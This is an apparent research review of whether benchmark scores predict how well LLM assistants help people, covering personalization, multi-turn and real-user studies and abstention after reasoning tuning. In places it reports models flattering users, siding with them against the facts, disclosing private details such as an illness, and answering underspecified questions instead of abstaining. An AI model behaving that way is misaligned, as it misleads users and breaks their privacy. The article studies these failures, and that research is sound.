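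Ten turns after a user stated a preference, most of the models the researchers tested followed it less than 10% of the time. The table shows what percentage of replies from three of the stronger models were acceptable when users asked about restaurants on a trip. The "reminded" columns show the results when the researchers added a sentence telling the model to consider the user's earlier preferences.

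| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, reminded | 300 turns | 300 turns, reminded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 45 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7 | 91 | 9 | 5 |
| o1-preview | 50 | 98 | 14 | 98 |

After ten turns, Gemini could find the preference and use it, but it rarely did so without a reminder. After 300 turns, the reminder no longer helped Gemini or Claude, which suggests that they could no longer find the preference. The only reasoning model of the three, o1-preview, still could. These models date from 2024, and their scores are low partly because PrefEval uses requests on which a generic answer fails. The earlier preference also always matters in PrefEval, so a model that brought it into every conversation, relevant or not, would do well.

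*Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduced PersonaMem, an exam that adds change over time. Its 20 invented users talk to an assistant in up to 60 sessions, and their tastes shift as things happen to them. One likes pizza, then discovers a gluten allergy. The model chooses among four replies, and the wrong ones rest on outdated or irrelevant facts. The answer key is specific to each person at each moment, so a closed-answer exam can test tailoring once the examiner has fixed who is asking.

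The best of the 15 models, including GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5, scored about 52%, where guessing would give 25%. The models did fairly well at recalling facts and following changes (60% to 70%) and worse at using the person's latest situation in a reply (30% to 50%). But some of the answers marked correct are debatable. One user likes yoga because the class meets at a fixed time each week, and later has no time to cook. The answer marked correct suggests scheduled weekly meal deliveries, on the grounds that the user loves routine. A friend might just as sensibly suggest something quick to make.

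### Finding out what the person needs

An assistant has no history to draw on with a new user. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025), first titled *Personalized Reasoning: Just-In-Time Personalization and Why LLMs Fail At It*, tests whether models can find out what a new user needs. It pairs questions from ten existing exams, including MMLU and SimpleQA, with 100 invented people. Each pairing has a few hidden preferences, such as little jargon or plenty of reassurance. The model can question a simulated user for up to five turns before it answers.

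Correctness gets its own mark. The score for fit is

fit = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + …,

where each g is a grade of up to 5 for how well the reply meets one preference, and the weights w show how much each preference matters and add up to 1. If plain language has a weight of 0.7 and scores 5, and reassurance has a weight of 0.3 and scores 2, the fit is 4.1.

The researchers compared three conditions: a generic reply, a reply after asking questions, and a reply from a model that had the preferences from the start. They reported

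100 × (fit after asking − generic fit) / (fit when told − generic fit).

A score of 100 means that asking worked as well as being told, and a negative score means that the generic reply suited the person better. Across 21 models and ten exams, 61 of the 210 scores (29%) were negative. The models asked about 1.5 questions on average, and those that asked more tended to fit their answers better. Accuracy also fell, from 65.2% with generic replies to 61.8% when the models were told the person's preferences and 60.1% when they had to ask. It fell most in competition math. Li and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning on math limits models to a few habitual ways of working, but they compared finished models, so they can't isolate the effect of training.

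Newer models weren't reliably better. Claude 3 Opus beat the later Claude Sonnet 4 on nine of the ten exams, although Claude Opus 4 had a positive score on all ten.

Two features of the design weaken the 29% figure. The score divides the change in fit by the gap between the generic fit and the fit when the model is told the preferences, so a small gap can make a small decline look large. If the generic fit is 3.0 and the fit when told is 3.2, a fall of 0.1 after asking gives a score of −50. More seriously, a language model decided which preferences were relevant to each person and question, and its choices matched the majority of three human annotators only 61.5% of the time, when a coin toss would match about half. Some models may have lost marks for ignoring wishes that no real reader would have. The drop in accuracy doesn't depend on how realistic the preferences were, so it is better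 evidence that adapting an answer can damage it.

### Assistants with a memory

Newer tests cover assistants that keep a record of the user, and penalize them for using it at the wrong time. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) calls this over-personalization and identifies three forms: bringing up personal details irrelevant to the question, siding with the user against the facts, and repeating the same details in every reply. On its 1,700 questions, adding a memory system lowered models' scores by 26% to 61%.

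Part of that drop is automatic, because a model without a memory has nothing personal to bring up. This doesn't apply to the scores for resisting users' false statements, where GPT-4o-mini scored 81.0 without a memory and between 37.8 and 44.4 with one. Better recall also doesn't guarantee better tailoring. GPT-4o-mini scored 77.9 on a separate memory test with a system called MEMOS and 48.7 with simple text retrieval, but it over-personalized more with MEMOS, scoring 41.9 on OP-Bench against 56.0 with simple retrieval (higher is better).

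The models in OP-Bench are small or old. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests stronger models on a much larger record. It starts from more than a million anonymized actions on Meta's social media platforms, such as likes and skipped posts. GPT-5.5 built 200 users around these actions, with messages, calendars and chats. The tasks include answering questions, ranking posts, replying to friends and deciding when to stay silent. Claude Opus 4.8 did best overall with 53.7%, just ahead of GPT-5.5 with 53.4%.

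These scores are similar to the 52% in the first PersonaMem, but that test was multiple choice with a single assistant, so the similarity doesn't show that models have failed to improve. Even a perfect assistant wouldn't get 100%, since some tasks require predicting which post a person will like next.

The more informative comparison is between giving the same model the user's entire history and giving it a summary of a few thousand tokens (word pieces) that the model wrote earlier. In the table, "fit" is the score for tailored chatbot replies, and "restraint" is the score for leaving out personal matters when they don't belong.

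| Model and record | Fit | Restraint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, full history | 46.6 | 75.4 |
| GPT-5.5, summary | 57.7 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, full history | 45.3 | 57.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, summary | 52.5 | 69.9 |

A summary helped both models tailor their replies, but it made GPT-5.5 less discreet and Gemini more discreet. Gemini revealed a private event, such as an illness or a divorce, in 36.6% of the cases designed to test this when it had the full history, and in 6.5% when it had the summary. The same feature can improve one model and harm another, so these results don't support a general verdict on memory.

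An assistant also has to use the facts it finds. In *P-ContextBench* (2026), another test of personal assistants, models often found relevant evidence about the user but didn't use all of it. In one set of tasks, 81% of the replies that fell short left out a necessary fact about the person's current situation.

### Who can mark a tailored answer

People can judge an answer against their own needs, but they also like being told that they are right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In the study's 2025 preprint, participants rated the flattering replies about 9% higher in quality and trusted the flattering model more. User ratings do help detect crude flattery. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found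 that people preferred neutral or mildly approving replies to critical ones, but gave lower ratings when the approval became excessive. Ratings are less useful for detecting mild flattery or mistakes that the user can't see. For example, a borrower may be happy with a repayment plan without realizing that it never clears the debt.

Experts can instead write criteria for each case. For the borrower, these might require the reply to explain why $40 a month isn't enough, mention free debt advice and avoid logarithms. HealthBench uses this method for medical conversations, and "expertise-tailored communication" is one of its seven themes, according to *Health-SCORE* (2026). For HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports. A language model marks the replies.

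Besides the cost, there are two other weaknesses. The experts have to guess what the person needs, and the marker may not adjust to an unusual case. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 model judges of safety in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* and found that they could learn from new information but rarely changed their verdicts when it contradicted their assumptions. In the study by Kempermann and colleagues, o3 did lower its scores for vulnerable users, but most people would expect poverty and illness to make advice riskier. A judge might not adjust as well for someone whose circumstances are less familiar.

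Outcomes are the most direct measure. The child can try a new problem, and the borrower's balance will show whether the advice worked. Outcomes can also contradict the other two kinds of mark. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), a study of teaching people a problem-solving strategy, model judges rated model-written explanations highly, but learners did no better with them than studying alone. Short explanations by experts helped the learners who had started out stronger. That last finding comes from an exploratory subgroup analysis, but it fits the expertise reversal effect.

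Outcomes take time to appear and depend on much besides the reply. A borrower may clear a debt because they found a better job. A trial would need about 1,560 people in each group to show that tailoring raises a success rate from 50% to 55%, given the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Developers can't run a trial that large for every new version of a model, so they have to rely on ratings and criteria for most decisions and occasionally check those measures against outcomes.

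### When a general answer is better

Knowing about a user can make an assistant's answers worse. *When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) examined factual questions that models got right without a user's history and wrong with it. In one experiment, small models acted as students and larger ones taught them. On 100 questions that the students couldn't answer at first, those with a personalized teacher ended up 10.5% less accurate on average. Real students might have noticed some of the errors, and the teachers were modest models from 2024, but the result suggests that more background doesn't always help.

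Old information can also mislead an assistant. PersonaMem-v3 tests whether a model relies on preferences the user no longer holds, for example by planning a cruise after the user has lost interest in one. GPT-5.5 made this mistake in 51.4% of these tests with one commercial memory system and in 25.7% with the written summary.

This is a good argument against tailoring on weak evidence, but a general answer also assumes an average reader, and the safety ratings suggest that this can serve vulnerable people badly. As with the choice between answering and abstaining, the assistant should be surer when a wrong guess about the person would do more harm. Simpler words slow an expert down by only a few seconds, so modest evidence is enough to use them, but the assistant needs far more evidence before it assumes that someone is in debt or mentions their divorce.

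The harm can also be separated from the benefit. Sun and colleagues built a detector that estimates when a user's history is distorting a factual answer and then reduces or removes its influence. On a test with equal numbers of factual and personal questions, the method raised the combined score by more than 50% on average, although only on small models.

When an assistant doesn't know who is asking, it can give a general answer and make it easy to ask for a tailored one. For compound interest, it could explain the idea in three sentences with the $100 example, then add, "If this is about a debt, tell me the balance and the rate, and I'll show you what it will cost and what to do first." The child can ignore the offer, and the borrower can accept it without the assistant having to guess that they're in trouble.

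## Whether exam scores carry over to conversations and real work

Someone choosing between an assistant that scores 95% on an exam and one that scores 85% wants to know which will help them more. Even if both do much worse in conversation, the exam still identifies the better one unless their order changes. The choice therefore depends on the order, but most studies measure how far scores fall between the exam and conversation.

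### The case for trusting exams

A model uses the same abilities in exams and in conversation. To solve a word problem, it has to understand a description, pick out the facts that matter and calculate correctly, and it has to do the same to help the dog owner. A model that gets better at one kind of task should therefore get better at most others.

Benchmark scores tend to rise together. The research institute Epoch AI relies on this when it combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee breaks the index down by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra led overall with 166 points, two more than Claude Fable 5.1 and four more than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also set a record in math, with 170, but its 164 in software engineering was behind Fable 5.1's 167. An overall score can narrow the choice to a few models, but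 it doesn't help much in choosing among them.

Agreement between benchmarks doesn't prove that any of them predicts how well a model helps people. But some of the skills described earlier have improved along with exam scores. On AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.2 was better than its predecessor at both giving right answers and avoiding wrong ones. On PrefDisco, however, Claude 3 Opus was better than the later Claude Sonnet 4 at finding out what people wanted. The most direct evidence that exam scores carry over comes from an experiment better known for showing how far scores fell.

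### Exam questions in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) turned benchmark questions into conversations to compare the same model on the same task in both forms. In one question, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which increases its value by 150%, and the model must work out his profit ($70,000). In the conversation, the user first says that a friend has sold his home and asks how much profit he made, then gives the purchase price, the cost of the repairs and the rise in value one message at a time. The researchers call splitting a question up this way "sharding".

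The researchers prepared 90 to 120 instructions for each of six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, giving commands to other software, solving elementary math problems, captioning tables, and summarizing documents. They tested 15 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ran each instruction ten times in each form. This produced more than 200,000 simulated conversations and cost about $5,000.

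GPT-4o-mini played the user. It had the whole instruction and revealed whichever piece best fit the exchange, so a model that asked for the purchase price would normally get it. The model under test was not told that more facts were coming. It could answer at every turn and only its best answer counted, so it had more chances than on the exam.

Scores still fell by an average of 39%. To check whether the rewording caused the drop, Laban and colleagues also gave the models all the pieces at once, as a list in a single message. The models then kept 95.1% of their original scores. The table shows GPT-4.1's average scores out of 100.

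| Task | Original instruction | All pieces at once | One piece at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Software commands | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Math problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

All 15 models lost between 34% and 50% of their scores, so their order hardly changed. On the five tasks every model took, the correlation between models' average scores on the original instructions and in conversation is 0.98, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The weakest models, which did badly in both forms, account for some of this, but among the 11 strongest the correlation is still about 0.80. A model that scored ten points higher on the original instructions scored about seven points higher in conversation.

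On this evidence, the exam was a good guide to which model would do best in conversation, though not to how well a model would do. However, the conversations contained the same problems as the exam, which made prediction easier. Buyers usually have to predict performance on a different kind of task, such as guessing from a math score how a model will handle a cover letter.

### Why the models got lost

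Laban and colleagues split the drop into a lower best case and higher variability. A model's best case is the 90th percentile of its scores over ten runs, its worst case is the 10th percentile, and its variability is the gap between them. In conversation, the best case was 16% lower than with the original instructions, and variability was 112% higher. GPT-4.1's best and worst cases were 82 and 68 with the original instructions, but 71 and 24 in conversation.

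The researchers conclude that the models lost little ability and a lot of reliability, but the two measures exaggerate this difference. Suppose a model solves a math problem in all ten runs of the exam version and in six of ten conversations. Its best-case score is 100 in both, but its variability rises from 0 to 100, so the loss of accuracy is counted entirely as unreliability. The figures still show that a model often succeeds and fails at the same task in the same kind of conversation, so in those cases it has the knowledge it needs.

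The transcripts suggest that models tend to go wrong by attempting a full answer too early, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then building on the faulty attempt when the real facts arrive. A model that assumes a sale price for Josh's house after the second message keeps that assumption in its context for the rest of the conversation. Long replies make this worse because they contain more assumptions. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, wrote replies about a third longer than the others' and did no better.

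Simple remedies didn't restore the exam scores. Warning the model that the request would probably arrive in parts raised scores by about 1%, and having the user repeat all the earlier pieces in every message helped more. In a smaller experiment with 31 complex instructions, splitting the instruction into just two parts was enough to make GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini much less reliable. Laban and colleagues advise people whose conversation has gone wrong to put everything they've said into one message and start again.

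Two separate skills are involved here. One is holding back an answer until the facts are in, a form of abstention that the exam gives no practice in because it always supplies the facts. The other is keeping track of new facts and dropping old assumptions they contradict, which a model needs to do even if it has asked all the right questions. The experiment doesn't show how much of the drop comes from each. It also doesn't measure how well the models ask questions, since the user eventually reveals everything whether or not the models ask.

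Laban and colleagues describe the experiment as a stress test. The simulated user adds a fact at almost every turn, never gives up, and never leaves out anything essential. All the tasks are in English, and none involves open-ended work such as creative writing. The researchers believe that models do even worse with real people. They may be right, but real people can also object to a wrong answer, which the simulated user doesn't do. The models tested date from 2024 and the first half of 2025.

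### Newer models, and users who change their minds

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reused 414 of the sharded tasks to test eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Average accuracy was 91.7% when the task came in one message and 55.4% when it came in pieces. This drop is as large as the earlier one, although this study scored only the final reply, and two of the eight models were small and older.

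The results differed greatly between subjects, which the average doesn't show. In programming, GPT-5.6 Luna fell only from 96% to 93% and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 98% to 95%. On database queries, the six stronger models scored between 92% and 99% with everything in one message, and between 36% and 43% with the facts spread out. The 36% to 43% range is suspiciously narrow for models from several companies and may partly reflect how the researchers split or marked those tasks.

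These results also cast more doubt on using the exam to rank models. Averaged over the four subjects, the six stronger models scored between 93% and 98% in one message and between 56% and 64% in pieces. GPT-5.6 Luna had the lowest score of the six in one message and the highest in pieces. When nearly every model gets nearly every exam question right, the small differences that remain do little to predict how the models will do in conversation.

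Chen and colleagues then had the user consider a change. In one task, the user is buying four bags for $300 in total. They ask about buying two instead, then decide against it. The answer should still be $300, and a model that says $150 has used the rejected quantity. Rejected proposals like this lowered accuracy by a further 8.1 percentage points, and accepted ones by 5.5. Even two questions that clarified a fact without changing it lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. When a rejected proposal turned a right answer into a wrong one, the wrong answer contained the rejected detail in about 60% of cases.

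Part of this effect is unrelated to turn-taking. Accuracy was 84.2% when a single message contained the whole task, the proposal and its rejection, compared with 91.7% without the proposal. An ordinary exam could therefore test for this confusion, but exam questions rarely include a proposal that is then rejected.

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, tested nine models on users who reveal facts late, revise earlier facts, and switch to a related task that uses some of the same facts, such as finding a restaurant and then booking it. The researchers wrote each conversation backwards from an exam question. The last message always leaves the model with the original problem, so they could mark the result with the original answer key. The table shows GPT-5.5's accuracy in percent when each kind of change happened twice.

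| What the user does | Math | Database queries | Search | Fixing software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says everything at once | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| Reveals facts late | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| Revises facts | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| Switches task | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| All three | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

In math, GPT-5.5 lost only three points when facts came late, while GPT-4.1 lost 21 in the sharding experiment. Newer models may have become better at waiting for facts. But the two tests aren't equally hard, because Tack and colleagues applied each change only twice, while sharding spreads out the entire problem. When Chen and colleagues spread out entire math problems, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 18 points. The results in the table are also quite noisy. GPT-5.5 did better at search with all three changes than with late facts alone, which is hard to explain except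 by chance, since there were only 100 search questions.

Switching tasks caused most of the drop in math and database query scores. To test whether models lose track of what the user wants, Tack and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to state the user's current request after each turn. It was right at least 96% of the time when the user gave facts late or revised them, but only 82% after two task switches. Restating the full request for GPT-5.5 at every turn raised its database score after switches from 65% to 75%, still short of the 80% it got with everything in one message. So earlier turns can interfere with a model's work even when it has the full current request.

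Three models, including GPT-5.1, scored 0% on fixing software when all three changes occurred. They tended to use up their 100 allowed actions per turn, mostly on reading files, before they had fixed anything, so the scores don't show a total loss of skill. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 86% to 84% under the same limit.

Most of these failures concern keeping track of the conversation, but one smaller test comes closer to measuring whether a model tailors its answers to the user. In *Quantifying Conversational Reliability of Large Language Models under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Myung (2026) had a user ask for answers of at most five sentences, talk about other things, and then pose a question that invites a long reply. GPT-4o kept to the limit 96% of the time when the request and the question came together, but 63% of the time when other topics came between them. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell less,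 from 96% to 89%. Both models are now old. Since they could follow this simple preference when it came with the question, the fault lies in not applying it later.

Models also differ in how they respond to correction, which an exam with a single reply can't show. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß discussed solvable and unsolvable math questions with several models. Some models resisted nearly every correction, even appropriate ones, while others were easily persuaded to change their answers.

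### Exam questions in the hands of real people

The tests so far rely on simulated or scripted users, who can behave quite differently from people. In the ChatBench experiment, Chang and colleagues had real people answer MMLU questions by chatting with GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. When the models answered alone, with the full question and no limit on length, their accuracy differed by 25 percentage points. When people used them, the gap shrank to 9 points, or to 5 if people had first tried the question themselves.

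GPT-4o was still ahead, so the exam scores ranked the two models correctly but greatly overstated the gap between them. People narrowed that gap because they sometimes spotted Llama's mistakes and often asked GPT-4o less clearly worded questions than the exam's.

The exam was worse at predicting which questions a model would help people with. The correlation between a model's accuracy on a question and people's accuracy with its help was only about 0.45. If people had always ended up with the answer the model would have given alone, the correlation would have been between 0.88 and 0.94. Only 34% of conversations worked like an exam, with the person copying the question more or less exactly, the model answering, and the person submitting that answer.

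Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations in which people gave a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o, on its own, had got right 50 times out of 50. GPT-4o gave them the right answer in 36% of these conversations, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong answer in 21%. In 69%, the person's first real message differed substantially from the exam question, and people often left out something essential, such as a number in a math problem. A model could have answered many of these underspecified requests correctly by noticing what was missing and asking for it.

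A trial at Oxford found a wider gap in medical advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, 1,298 people in the UK worked through scenarios written by doctors. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

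Given the full scenario, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. For people using the same models, the rates were below 34.5% and 44.2%, respectively. These people were no better than the control group at choosing what to do and worse at naming conditions. GPT-4o alone was 16 points better than Llama 3 at choosing a course of action, but neither model gave its users a clear advantage over the control group.

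Information was lost in both directions between people and the models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people described their symptoms incompletely. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts and found that 16 opened with a message that gave only part of the necessary information. Doctors expect this and ask questions, because a patient may not know which symptoms matter. This part of the gap between exam scores and performance in conversation therefore concerns skill at asking questions.

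Even when the right condition came up, people often didn't include it in their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only about a third of the suggestions were right, so people had to choose among them without knowing how. A tailored reply that explained which possibility was most urgent, and why, might have helped them more. Some people may also have ignored good advice for reasons of their own.

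One failure in the trial was inconsistency. Two people sent the model very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether a medical exam could have predicted these results. They chose 236 questions from MedQA, a collection based on medical licensing exams, to match the conditions in their scenarios. Scores on these questions were largely unrelated to how people did with the same model on the same scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded. Simulated patients did better than real people, and their results only weakly predicted how real people did.

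These weak relationships are consistent with the 0.98 from the sharding experiment. That figure comes from comparing models that range from very weak to strong, so differences in ability matter most. ChatBench and the Oxford trial mostly compare questions or scenarios put to the same few models, so the result depends much more on what people say to the model and what they do with its reply.

Both studies have limits. The Oxford participants imagined an illness, and people in real pain might describe their symptoms more fully, or panic and describe them worse. ChatBench participants answered someone else's exam questions for ten cents per right answer. The Oxford data come from August to October 2024, and ChatBench used models from the same year. Newer models may ask more questions or explain better, but higher exam scores alone don't show that they do.

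### When conversation makes up for a failed exam

An exam can also make a model look worse than it is, because it gives no chance to fix a mistake. In *Interactive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Multi-Requirement Software Engineering Tasks* (AAAI 2026), Rontogiannis, Peyrard and colleagues tested this with 55 programming tasks. Each task has several requirements, some of which depend on others. For example, a model that fails to load the data can't get credit for training a system on it. After each attempt, a second model, acting as an interviewer, gave hints about the requirements the program had failed.

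The results are more mixed than the researchers' conclusion that single-turn benchmarks "severely underestimate" what models can do. With GPT-4.1-mini giving the hints, o4-mini went from meeting 50.6% of the requirements to 58.9%, and from third place to first. GPT-4o-mini improved by about seven points and o3-mini by one. But GPT-4.1-mini fell from 55.0% to 45.6% when it got hints from a copy of itself, and the old GPT-3.5 fell from 35.5% to 6.6%, partly because it struggled to write out a complete program again.

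The gains probably overstate how much an ordinary user could help a model, because the interviewer could see a correct solution. One of its hints named the exact function and dataset to use, and a user who knew that much would need little help from the model. All the models improved most at finding data and setting up the programming environment, where a single fact can remove the obstacle.

ChatBench offers better evidence that conversation can help, since its users didn't have the answers. People using Llama scored higher than the model alone on 44% of questions and lower on 39%, while people using GPT-4o scored higher on 15% and lower on 57%. People therefore added more to the weaker model, and its exam score understated what they could achieve with it. When people tried a question before consulting either model, 54% of their wrong answers became right and 10% of their right answers became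 wrong.

The models' ranking can change here as well. o4-mini started behind GPT-4.1-mini but finished well ahead, because it could use feedback and GPT-4.1-mini apparently couldn't. Using feedback is different from asking for it, but both matter in a conversation, and a single reply doesn't show whether a model can do either.

### Work that takes more than one answer

People increasingly hand assistants whole tasks, and exam scores can mislead more about these. Epoch AI has tested models on jobs its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to people. Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026) that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. The two were also close on Epoch's benchmark index, at 164 and 166.

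A month later, index scores and results on work tasks diverged. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were about level at the top of the index, but on Epoch's own tasks Astra again averaged 65%, while Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Most of the weaknesses were in judgment. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. Asking better clarifying questions wouldn't fix these problems. Their only connection to tailoring is that a good report, like a good reply, has to start with what the reader most needs to know.

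Epoch's tasks come from one small research organization, and another test of professional work ranks the same two models in the opposite order. In the industry newsletter *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and finance, although they found it poor at software engineering. When the leading models are this close, which one is better depends on the user's own work. A law firm would learn more from trying both on a few of its own cases than from any of these rankings.

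*Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) describes 100 tasks based on patterns in how people use AI agents, which are models that carry out work with files and tools. A typical request is 43 words long and comes with a folder of 188 files, some out of date or contradictory. GPT-6 Astra completed 62.5% of attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 61.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol 61.4%. The models that lead the exam rankings also lead here, within 1.1 percentage points of each other.

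The strict marking may make the models look less useful than they are. In a task about planning a group dinner, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right restaurant, but 331 failed only because they didn't name the files that supported the choice. Most people planning a dinner wouldn't mind that omission, but someone reconciling a company's payments would need the file names to check the result.

Koc also reports that GPT-6 Astra, given three tries at each task, succeeded at least once on 75.1% of the tasks and all three times on 48.8%. Its results therefore varied on about a quarter of the tasks, although a few of these differences may come from the model that did the marking. With only one try per question, an exam would give a score of about 62% and couldn't distinguish the tasks Astra always completes from those it completes only sometimes.

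## Experiments that compare models before and after exam-style training

Two finished models differ in many ways besides their exam scores, such as size, age and training data. If a reasoning model asks fewer questions than an older chatbot, any of these differences could be the reason. To find out whether exam tuning makes a model worse at helping people, researchers need to test the same model before and after tuning, or at least compare a tuned model with the one its developers started from.

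### Three meanings of "worse"

The claim that exam tuning makes models worse could mean that a skill gets worse, that it improves more slowly than exam scores, or that the model never learns it. The invented figures below show each pattern for a model whose accuracy rises from 50% to 80%. The abstention rate is the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines to answer.

| Pattern | Abstention rate before (%) | Abstention rate after (%) |
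|---|---|---|
| Decline | 40 | 25 |
| Slower improvement | 40 | 45 |
| Never learned | 2 | 2 |

To show that a skill declined, researchers need a lower score on the same test after training, and some assurance that the model received only exam tuning in between. To show that the skill improved more slowly than exam accuracy, they need scores for both before and after training. Even then, the comparison is partly a matter of judgment, because a five-point gain in abstention and a thirty-point gain in accuracy aren't on the same scale. To show that a model never learned a skill, researchers have to find almost none of it before training. They should also show that the model can learn the skill from suitable examples, since otherwise the test may just be too hard.

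People who switch to the tuned model get less careful replies only if the skill has declined. If the skill has improved, but more slowly than the exam scores, they are still better off, though by less than the scores would suggest.

### Reasoning models and their starting points

AbstentionBench, the source of the dog owner's request, contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Kirichenko and colleagues sort them into six kinds: nobody knows the answer, the premise is false, the answer may have changed since the model's training, the answer is a matter of opinion, the context lacks a necessary fact, or the user's intention is unclear. For math and science, they took questions from GSM8K, GPQA and MMLU and deleted everything before the final question. Doing this to the word problem about the dog would leave only "How many milligrams does the dog get each day?"

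Two of the reasoning models they tested were trained from known earlier models. DeepSeek made one by training Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on reasoning generated by its larger model R1, a method called distillation. The other, s1.1, began as Qwen2.5 32B Instruct. The table shows averages over all the datasets, in percent.

| Model | Accuracy | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 78 | 66 |
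| R1 distillation of Llama 3.3 | 81 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 75 | 71 |
| s1.1 32B | 80 | 43 |

Abstention fell by 20 percentage points in one pair of models and 28 in the other. The paper reports the average drop as 24%, but that figure is in percentage points, and the drop relative to the original rates is about 35%. The decline also appeared on math and science questions, where reasoning models are meant to excel.

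It says little about RLVR, however, because both models learned by imitating written reasoning, which is a different kind of exam tuning.

The marking was also imperfect. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified each reply as an abstention or not, and it agreed with human annotators 88% of the time. The annotated replies came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, which are not reasoning models, so the marker may be less accurate on the reasoning models that matter most here. The researchers also cut off s1.1's working at 4,000 tokens and added the words "Final Answer:", which may have prompted it to answer instead of abstaining. Still, the marker would have to undercount abstentions much more for reasoning models than for ordinary ones to create gaps of 20 and 28 points.

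Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, found a similar loss with different questions and a different grader, GPT-4o. They removed one number from each of 582 GSM8K problems. Qwen2.5 32B Instruct abstained on 44.0% of them, its R1 distillation on 24.6% and s1.1 on 16.0%. In an easier set, the question didn't match the story at all. For example, after a description of Paco's cookies, the question was how many pencils "she" has. The Instruct model abstained on 98.3% of these, the distillation on 88.3% and s1.1 on 57.0%. On the hardest set, based on competition math, s1.1 matched the Instruct model's 15.4%.

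OpenAI's o1 doesn't fit the pattern. It had the highest abstention rate of any model on Fan and colleagues' altered GSM8K problems, 55.7%. On AbstentionBench it averaged 66% for abstention, slightly below GPT-4o's 69% but far above the two open reasoning models, and its accuracy was 80%. OpenAI hasn't released the model it trained into o1, so outsiders can't tell whether that training made it better or worse at abstaining. But o1's results show that a strong reasoning model can be better at abstaining than s1.1.

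### Six more pairs, and some people

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, extended the comparison to six model pairs, including newer models such as Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1. They drew 500 test questions from AbstentionBench and 500 from QuestBench and its complete counterparts. In the prompt, they warned the models that information might be missing and instructed them to abstain as soon as they noticed this.

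Even with the warning, reasoning models did worse on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. The ordinary versions did better on unanswerable questions overall, mainly because of four of the six pairs. The gap between answering and abstaining was clearly wider in the reasoning versions, and Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute this to how those versions were trained.

A wider gap doesn't necessarily mean that abstention got worse, though. Suppose an ordinary model answers 60% of answerable questions correctly and abstains on 70% of unanswerable ones, while its reasoning version scores 80% and 70%. The gap has shifted by 20 points, but abstention hasn't changed. The study's main statistical test measures the gap, so it supports abstention improving more slowly than accuracy at least as well as it supports abstention declining.

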